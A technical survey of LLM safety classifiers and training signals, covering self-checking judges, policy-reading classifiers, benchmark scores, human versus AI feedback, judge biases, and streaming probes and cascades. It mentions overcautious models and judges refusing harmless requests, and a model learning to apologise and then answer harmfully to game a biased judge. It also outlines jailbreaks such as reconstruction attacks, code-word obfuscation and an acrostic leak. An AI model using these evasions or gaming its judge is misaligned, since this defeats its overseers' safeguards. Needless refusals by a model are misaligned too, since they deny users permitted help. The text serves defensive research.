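Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask an existing language model whether an answer is harmful. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The software inserts the finished answer into a fixed prompt that asks whether the text is harmful, then sends the prompt to a fresh copy of the same model or to a different model. The model checking the answer never receives the original request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it directly. However, it also can't recognise harm that is apparent only from the request, such as when the request defines a code word that the answer uses.

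The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and used both models as judges. Both caught between 96% and 100% of the harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of the harmless ones. When the question about harm came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet, and 80% of GPT-3.5's. Putting the question after the text lowered those rates to 9% and 38%.

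Phute and colleagues' test was easy in two respects. They picked out explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, and they could not get a well-known attack based on automatically optimised text to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) notes that Phute and colleagues did not thoroughly test attacked inputs. In its own experiments, models still recognised harmful text containing strings designed to confuse them, whereas Llama Guard and commercial moderation services failed. It also acknowledges that attacks on the judging model exist.

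Self-examination saves the cost of collecting data and training a classifier, and a developer can add it to an existing product in an afternoon. But the operator has to pay for another run of a large model on every answer, and users have to wait until the model has checked the complete text.

### Reading the policy at run time

When a company changes its rules, a classifier with fixed categories usually needs new data and more training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two classifiers, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a policy as input along with the text they classify. Anyone can download them. Llama Guard also takes its categories as input at run time, but it outputs a label immediately, while OpenAI's classifiers first reason about how the policy applies.

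To keep the victim's identity secret as well as the murderer's, the bookshop would only have to add a sentence to the policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such changes take hours instead of weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that developers can also read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a decision. This can help them find an ambiguous rule, although the model may give a plausible explanation for a wrong label.

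OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach when a subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train one, or when a well-explained label matters more than speed. The main drawbacks are the time and computing power it requires. OpenAI uses the same approach internally, and Maginative reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

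Accuracy is also limited. On an internal OpenAI test with multiple policies, the larger model was right in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared their trained classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was given instructions instead of being trained for the task. In some versions, the larger model could also reason first or see 32 examples. The smaller trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, blocked fewer ordinary conversations and used less computing power than any of these versions. Running a trained classifier takes little computing power, so building one is worth the effort for a service with heavy traffic and stable rules. A small website with unusual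 rules may do better with a model that is given the site's policy in its prompt.

### How open classifiers score

Researchers usually compare safety classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

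Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 of these along with 40 harmless ones. Its precision is 80/120 ≈ 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is about 0.73, or 73 if reported out of 100. Accuracy would be misleading here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time, even though its recall would be zero.

F1 also depends on what share of the test answers are harmful. The classifier in this example catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags about 4.4% of harmless ones. If half of the answers were harmful, its F1 score would be 87, but even a classifier that flagged everything would score 67. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, as is plausible for real traffic, the first classifier's score would be about 3, because false positives would far outnumber correct detections.

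Kavumba and colleagues compared open classifiers on six sets of answers and took the scores of earlier systems from published results. WildGuard comes from academic researchers, ShieldGemma from Google and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba. The number after each name is the parameter count in billions.

| Classifier | Average F1 | XSTest | HarmBench | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
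| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 70.5 | 89.8 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 68.9 | 88.9 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 42.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 62.3 | 86.3 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 44.2 |
| ShieldGemma (27) | 65.6 | 83.0 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 74.9 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| WildGuard (7) | 81.4 | 94.7 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict (8) | 83.6 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 70.5 |
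| StreamGuard (8) | 81.9 | 89.9 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 69.2 |

Size explains little of the difference between classifiers. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, did much better than ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, and Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than its smaller predecessor. A classifier's score can also vary widely between data sets. Llama Guard 4 scored 88.9 on XSTest, which contains many harmless answers that look dangerous, but 42.5 on SafeRLHF.

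A classifier can score poorly on a test set partly because data sets define harm differently. Under Llama Guard's original rules, for example, a reply to someone who expresses suicidal thoughts is unsafe unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is kind. If a test set's labellers did not use this rule, a classifier that follows it correctly will lose points.

Qwen3Guard shows the effect of such choices because it has a strict setting, which counts borderline text as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts it as safe. On user prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.5 with the strict setting and 82.8 with the loose one. On prompts from the first Aegis data set, the same model scored higher with the strict setting, at 90.8 compared with 76.3 for the loose one.

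A classifier can also gain an advantage from training on data similar to its tests. StreamGuard learned from the training portions of BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's data, so three of its six tests used text from the same sources, with similar labelling. It also learned from Qwen3Guard's judgements, which may have brought the two classifiers' scores closer together.

The published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard cover prompts, not answers, so they aren't in the table. On ToxicChat, the 120-billion-parameter version scored 79.3, while the much smaller Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 on its loose setting. On OpenAI's moderation data set, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9 and Qwen3Guard 80.7. Different teams ran these tests, so small gaps mean little, but reading a policy at run time did not give the larger model a clear lead over a small trained classifier.

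## Human and automated training signals compared

Several research groups have compared human and automated feedback by training the same language model with each. Automated feedback usually worked as well or better. But most of these experiments changed something besides the source of the labels, such as the raters' instructions or the attack prompts.

### Harmless answers and needless refusals

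In the Constitutional AI project, Bai and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with RLHF and with AI feedback, so the main difference was whether people or a model had judged harm. Crowdworkers then talked with two models at once and chose the better answer to each message. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, covering 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The models trained with AI feedback were rated more harmless than the RLHF models, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness.

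The test instructions favoured the new method. Raters had to prefer an answer that explained its objections to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the RLHF model came from an earlier period, when workers had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. The model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because it became more evasive, although it kept improving on an automated measure of harmfulness based on 256 answers to each of 64 attack prompts. The experiment shows that AI feedback can implement a new standard without new human labels of harm, but it does not show that people would have done worse if they had labelled the training data under the new instructions.

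In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a cleaner comparison by changing only the labels and keeping the training conversations and pairs of answers fixed. They used Anthropic's published harmlessness data, with more than 40,000 pairs. One reward model learned from the crowdworkers' original choices, and another from those of a large version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same small version of PaLM 2.

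Human evaluators rated 88% of the answers from the model trained with AI feedback as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Adjusting for answer length changed these figures only slightly, to 91%, 78% and 64%. For helpful dialogue and summarising, the evaluators did not significantly prefer either kind of training.

The reward model trained on AI labels was slightly worse than the one trained on human labels at predicting human choices it had not seen (69.7% accuracy compared with 72.1%), yet it produced the safer language model. Inconsistent human labels may explain this, since Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A single judge applying one standard could give a clearer signal than many people applying different ones, but Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also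 did not measure whether the safer model refused harmless requests, and a refusal counts as a harmless answer.

In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues measured both safety and refusals of harmless requests. The annotators for their human-feedback baseline had labelled similar prompts under similar instructions for several months, and they rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. In blind ratings by the research team, all of the resulting model's answers were safe, but it answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. For the model trained with automated rules, 97.3% of answers were safe, and it answered 97.0% of harmless requests.

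Mu and colleagues combined the two percentages into an F1 score, which gives safety and usefulness equal weight. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, and the model trained with human feedback scored 91.7. On a test of this size, the model trained with rules gave about ten more unsafe answers and refused about 35 fewer harmless requests. A company worried about biological weapons might reasonably prefer the model trained with human feedback, while a company that runs a general assistant might not.

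The excessive caution came partly from gaps in the human data. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of annotators giving such refusals a low rating. The researchers had to fix the data before making the comparison. They also trained a model on only 518 human-rated answers, the number of human-labelled answers the rule-based method needed. That model was slightly less safe and refused slightly more harmless requests than the one trained on all the human data.

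### Small models trained on their own attacks

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) automated the attacks as well as the labels. They tested their method, Self-MOA, on four open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. To measure what the new training added, they first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers.

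Self-MOA then repeats the following steps:

1. The software draws 1,000 prompts from a pool that initially holds 12,400 harmful requests from existing data sets.
2. One attacker model writes a variation on each prompt, and the software discards those too similar to earlier ones. A second attacker model disguises the purpose of the rest.
3. The model in training writes several answers to each disguised prompt. Llama Guard 3 scores their safety, and another model scores their helpfulness.
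4. Prompts that drew out an answer both unsafe and helpful become training data for the two attackers.
5. Pairs of answers with sufficiently different scores become training data for the model under attack. Once there are 1,000 pairs, a variant of DPO updates the model, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness.

Each model went through five to eight updates over 15 rounds. For comparison, Saha and colleagues trained the same models, also without their original safety training, on PKU-RLHF, a set of about 70,000 human-labelled examples. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data. Its average safety score was 17.1% better on six sets of attack prompts, but its helpfulness was 6.75% lower. On SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 harmful questions plus disguised versions, safety was 12.3% better and helpfulness 7.5% higher. These percentages compare scores from evaluator models,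 so the 17.1% figure does not mean that 17.1% fewer attacks succeeded.

A small human evaluation gave a less consistent result. Four people with experience in AI safety evaluation rated answers to 30 prompts per model, with one person rating each answer. The table shows their average safety ratings, where 5 is safest.

| Model | Self-MOA | Human-labelled PKU-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.20 | 2.13 |
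| Gemma 3 1B | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Self-MOA's overall average was 7.9% higher than that of the human-labelled data, but it was ahead on only two of the four models. Without Gemma 2, the averages were 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for the human-labelled data. Self-MOA's advantage on Gemma 2 was also unusually large in the automated scores, where it made the model 36.3% safer than the human-labelled data did.

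The experiment also changed both the prompts and the source of the labels. Self-MOA looked for the weaknesses of each particular model, whereas PKU-RLHF was a fixed collection of prompts. Self-MOA's advantage could therefore come from better-targeted attacks rather than from automated labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed people to label the answers to Self-MOA's attacks. Saha and colleagues also warn that the method may perform differently on models that still have their safety training, as most models do when developers start to improve them.

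### Labels for safety classifiers

The evidence on classifiers is thinner. For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes with two kinds of labels. The synthetic-data pipeline gave each exchange a hard label, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. A large classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 gave soft labels, which are probabilities. An ambiguous exchange might get a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.7. The paper reports in a footnote, without figures, that both kinds led to similar performance.

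Both signals were automated. The large classifier was a Constitutional Classifier, so its judgements were not independent of the pipeline's. The result suggests that developers can transfer a large classifier's knowledge to a very small one. The experiment can't show how either signal compares with human labels, because none of its probes were trained on people's judgements of individual exchanges.

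OpenAI's 2022 moderation experiments come closer to such a comparison. In them, human-labelled traffic helped more than synthetic examples. But language models wrote much poorer examples at the time, and the two sets differed in their texts as well as their labels.

More recent tests often use a model to label the test data too. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected 41,944 answers from seven open models and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label them. Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard 3's F1 score on these labels from 0.25 to 0.81. Llama Guard 3 probably improved partly by learning Gemini's definition of harm, because Gemini labelled both the training and test data.

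### Errors of automated judges

Automated feedback still contains a good deal of human judgement. Llama Guard's first version learned from labels by Meta's red team. The grader for OpenAI's rule-based rewards had been fine-tuned on examples of helpful conversations. Some of the Constitutional AI models learned from a judge that had been trained with RLHF. PaLM 2, the judge in Google's experiment, had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning from human preferences. In every case, people also wrote the rules or instructions. The experiments therefore compare human labels on every example with human judgement that reaches the model indirectly, through rules and earlier training.

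How well a judge reproduces human labels depends on the material. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model and a human annotator who did not see Claude's labels each labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. They agreed on which answers gave harmful help with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

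Judges also disagree with one another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between different judges' verdicts on the same answers, and warns against treating any one judge's results as the truth. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 answers as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, but these similar totals do not show how often the two disagreed about the same answer.

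Some automated judges are too strict. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts with human labels on 1,710 answers from assistants with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The judge missed only 6 of the 260 answers that humans labeled unsafe, but it marked as unsafe 147 of the 1,450 that they labeled safe. Training on verdicts like these would teach a model to avoid harm, but also to refuse harmless requests.

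Judges can also respond to features that have nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, copied answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and added an apology to the start of each copy. They left the rest, including any harmful content, unchanged. Eleven models then judged which version was safer or whether the two were tied. The correct verdict was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. Its net preference, the percentage of wins for that version minus the percentage for the original, was 97 points. GPT-4o's was 83 points. Cohere's Command R favored the original by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

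Apologies mattered less when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. To correct for the order effect, Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Averaging can't remove a preference for apologies, because the apology stays with its answer in both orders.

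A judge can agree closely with people and still have such biases. In ordinary data, most answers that begin with an apology are safe, so a judge that relies on apologies will usually agree with human raters. If developers used such a judge for reinforcement learning, the language model could learn to apologise and then give the harmful answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges agreed better with people and were less sensitive to these features, but were still affected by them. Larger judges were not consistently more robust. The judges in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

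A judge model's safety training can also interfere with its verdicts. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) could not report results for Llama 3 as a judge of harmlessness because too many harmful texts triggered the model's safety mechanism and led to invalid verdicts. Mu and colleagues used a grader trained only to be helpful, which identified forbidden content more precisely.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, reports that judges may also favour answers from related models or answers that resemble their own style. For this reason, the study of English and Chinese answers used a judge from a company whose models it was not testing. Training pipelines, including Anthropic's, often use a judge related to the model being trained.

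The model that writes the examples and the model that judges them can both miss the same kind of attack. Suppose the bookshop trains its assistant with one model that writes attacks and another that checks the answers for the murderer's name. The first never writes a request for a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the name, and the second doesn't detect the name in such a poem. The training data will then either contain no such attacks or label the answers to them as harmless. If the bookshop also tests the assistant with these two models, it may get a perfect score. More data from the same models will not reveal the mistake, but a customer might find it by asking for such a poem.

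### Disagreement among human raters

Agreement with people is an uncertain standard, because people often disagree about harm. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of their answers. The two gave the same label in 92.6% of cases, which sounds high, but most of the answers were harmless. One person marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. If both had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, they would still have agreed 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

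κ = (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.66

Gemini marked 163 answers as harmful. Its kappa was 0.83 with the first human rater and 0.67 with the second, so it agreed with each of them at least as well as they agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for another rater on this material. But the result doesn't show that Gemini was more accurate than either person, because there was no independent record of which answers were harmful. Gemini may simply have used about the same threshold for harm as the first rater.

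Averaging or discarding disputed labels can remove useful information. *DisaBench* (2026) studied harm to disabled people, and its raters gave the highest harm ratings to categories related to their own disabilities. Their average agreement on whether an answer was harmful, measured by kappa, was only 0.31, and individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. A fifth person settled 143 disputed cases and marked 57 of them as harmful. Including these cases raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%, so the researchers would have underestimated the harm if they had discarded them.

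An automated judge can make labels more consistent by applying one interpretation of the rules to every example, but it does not settle disagreements among informed people. Developers can find these disagreements only if they collect several human opinions and keep the individual labels.

### Cost, speed and the case for mixing

The clearest advantage of automated labels is their low price. Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison of two summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human labelling service. The GPT-4 figure includes asking the model twice, once with the summaries in each order. The estimate uses 2023 prices and leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts, who may be necessary for subjects such as chemistry.

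Automated labels are also faster to change. When a company revises its policy, it can edit the rules and generate the labels again, whereas with human labels it may need people to relabel old examples or collect new ones. Writing good rules still takes time, as it did for Fable 5's biology classifier.

Written rules make the goals of training easier to audit. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, while anyone can read a short constitution. But a constitution does not show how a model applies it, so people still have to check the model's labels. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two reviewers checked 128 labels used to train a safety classifier and agreed with 100% and 99.2% of them. A sample this small can miss rare errors. If 1% of all labels were wrong, a random sample of 128 would contain no errors about 28% of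 the time. Bai and colleagues also warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly observed.

The main argument for mixing the two signals is that they solve different problems. More automated labels reduce random error, but they do not correct a judge that is wrong in the same way every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes methods that combine many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. In a simple version, a judge might mark 8% of 100,000 answers as harmful. People then check a random 1,000 of those answers and find that 10% are harmful, though the judge marked only 8% of that sample. The developers can then estimate that the judge's overall figure is about two percentage points too low, and they can examine the missed cases and correct the rules.

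Other projects use people mainly for difficult cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) gave human annotators only the prompts on which a group of models was uncertain, meaning that the models' average estimated probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students labelled about 320 prompts each. *DT-Guard* (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 relabel 1.9 million existing examples. It kept those whose new label matched the original and used repeated voting and expert checks to resolve conflicts. Both approaches save human effort, but they can miss errors that the models make with confidence. If no model recognises a new kind of attack, all of them may give it a low score and no person will look at it, so random checks remain useful.

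Experiments that combine human and automated training signals have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones for summarising. Summaries from the combined method were preferred to the starting model's in 71% of comparisons, and those from human feedback alone in 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mu and colleagues found a benefit for safety. When they added automated rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels, refusals of harmless requests fell by 16%. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut these refusals by 10% and also made the language model safer.

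| | Human feedback | Automated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Instructions and a judgement on each example, and often the attacks | Rules, sample judgements and checks, and often the first attack prompts |
| Cost per label | About $0.67 in Google's 2023 estimate, and more for experts | About $0.06 in the same estimate |
| Coverage of rare attacks | Inventive attackers can find new methods, but produce few examples of each | Models can produce many variations, but may miss methods that neither the writer nor the judge recognises |
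| Typical errors | Inconsistent standards, limited technical knowledge, rewards for evasive answers | Bias towards apologies or a position in the list, false alarms, the same mistake repeated across the data |
| Speed of change | Slow if a new policy requires relabelling | Fast once people have agreed on and written the new rules |
| Ease of audit | People can explain single decisions, but the overall standard is hard to see | The rules are easy to read, but people must sample the labels to see how the judge applies them |

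## Checking an answer while it is being written

Most chat services show an answer as the model produces it, which leaves a safety classifier little time to act. If the service instead checks the complete answer before showing any of it, the user has to wait eight seconds for a 400-token answer generated at 50 tokens per second. If it shows the text first and checks it afterwards, the user may already have read the dangerous part. Checking during generation avoids both problems, but the classifier then has to judge unfinished text many times per answer.

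Repeated checks take a lot of compute. According to Anthropic, the first Constitutional Classifiers increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the increase to roughly 1% in the successor system and fixed a vulnerability that attackers had found in the original.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Anthropic's original classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and attackers exploited this in two ways. In reconstruction attacks, they scattered the pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble it. In output obfuscation attacks, they got the model to disguise its answer, for instance with code words explained only in the request.

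Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

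The exchange classifier closes the gap by reading each batch of the answer together with the request. It also makes reconstruction attacks easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the scattered question in its answer, and the result resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to flag.

Rereading the whole conversation for every batch would be very slow. With a 1,000-token request and a 400-token answer in batches of 20, the classifier would process about 25,000 tokens. The software therefore stores the classifier's intermediate results (a technique called prompt caching), so the classifier processes each of the 1,400 tokens only once.

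The researchers used their request classifier, which was trained on synthetic data from a constitution, as the exchange classifier, with no special training for checking answers. In red teaming, it had fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt as the original pair of separate request and answer classifiers. But it used 50% more compute, because the answers were now checked by a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of a smaller one.

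### A cheap first stage

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a large classifier that checks everything uses most of its computing power on ordinary conversations. In a cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. A false positive in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can flag far more exchanges than a system that blocks whatever it flags.

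If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each classifier on all traffic, and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, the total cost is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

The small classifier in Anthropic's cascade used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on all traffic. The small classifier accounted for 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of the cascade's compute.

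The reported compute savings also include improvements unrelated to the cascade. The second-stage classifier, based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, by itself used a third as much compute as the earlier exchange classifier. The whole cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the earlier classifier, so adding the first stage accounted for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple sum predicts.

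A cascade can catch only the harmful exchanges that its first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage flags 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

Under this formula, compute could not fall below 0.33 even if the first stage escalated nothing, so further savings required a first stage that used much less compute.

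### Training a probe on unfinished text

At each token, a linear probe multiplies each of the protected model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The raw score z_t, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability of harm, which is above 0.5 when z_t is above zero.

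Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 models, whose sizes are public, to compare how much computation a probe and a separate classifier need. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each in the 27-billion-parameter version, so a probe on all layers needs 188,416 weights. It performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

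Training the probe is harder than running it, because labels for whole exchanges are unreliable for unfinished text. If the same harmless opening appears in both a harmful and a harmless exchange, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for it. The researchers changed the training in two ways.

First, they averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

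Suppose 15 tokens in a harmless answer score −4 and one scores 8 by mistake. On its own, the score of 8 means a probability of harm above 0.999, but the average of all 16 scores is only −3.25. Averaging causes a short delay. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when the harmful part begins, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. At run time, the system uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so it needs to store only one number.

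The second change gives some tokens more weight in the loss than others:

loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

As before, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal they are. When τ is very high, all tokens count equally, and when it is very low, only the highest score counts, much as in the last phase of training for Anthropic's earlier answer classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

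The following table works through an exchange with four averaged scores. The last two columns show the loss at each point before weighting.

| Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.0003 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| Weighted total | 1 | 0.014 | 4.87 |

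If the exchange is harmful, the probe has rated the opening as harmless and the rest as harmful, which may be correct. The opening has large losses, but its weights are so small that it adds only about 0.001 to the total. With equal weights, the total would be 1.80, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the probe to rate harmless text as harmful.

If the exchange is harmless, the score of 5 in the same set of scores is a serious false positive, and it receives 95% of the weight. Equal weights would again give 1.80, penalising this false positive no more than the correct reading of a harmful exchange.

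The probe cannot avoid the penalty by rating an entire harmful exchange as harmless. If all four scores were −4, each would have a weight of 0.25 and the loss would be 4.02. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their scores would not work, because the score of −4 would then count for more than the score of 2, and the loss would penalize the probe for confidently rating a harmless opening as harmless.

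Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small first-stage classifier and almost as few as the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out either the averaging or the softmax weights made the results worse, as did reading fewer layers.

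The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after much of the harmful text had appeared, so the 1.4% figure may be too low.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts by harmfulness. Two separate classifiers ranked them more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier did, although all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for this average on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which could exaggerate it, but equal weights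 worked almost as well.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The evidence is mixed. The probes that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on single-turn text missed much of the harmful text from multi-turn attacks. A second classifier that reads the text itself offers some protection against such failures, but only if the probe escalates the exchange to it.

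In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose a student asks why a pesticide is poisonous, and the probe scores the answer 3. If the classifier scores it −4, the final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, which is below a threshold of zero, so the answer continues. If the classifier scores it 2, the final score is 1.65 + 0.90 = 2.55, and the answer stops.

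From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares this system's compute use with that of the earlier designs.

| System | What reads every exchange | What reads escalated exchanges | Share escalated | Compute, relative to the first system |
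|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | – | – | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | – | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small internal model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | A linear probe | Claude Haiku 4.5, combined with the probe | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

By a rough calculation, the second stage accounts for most of the remaining 3.5% in added compute. Running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic would take 50%, a third of the exchange classifier's 150%, so running it on 5.5% of traffic takes about 2.8%. If the probe escalated twice as much traffic, the system would need nearly twice as much compute.

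Anthropic's other figure, about 1%, is relative to the protected model rather than the old classifiers, and is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, although they involve different protected models.

### Forecasting harm from an unfinished answer

Developers who can't read the protected model's activations need a classifier that works on text. They can train it to find the point where an answer becomes harmful. StreamGuard instead estimates how likely the answer is to become harmful, using training targets that come from sampled continuations. Suppose the bookshop's assistant has written "The murderer is". These words reveal nothing yet, so a classifier that looks for the point of harm should let them pass. StreamGuard should give them a high score, because most continuations would name the culprit.

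Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing of these decisions on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked where the harm began. The table compares StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of Alibaba's classifier designed to detect where harm begins. A decision is "on time" if it comes by the end of the marked sentence. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard-Stream is on its strict setting.

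| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

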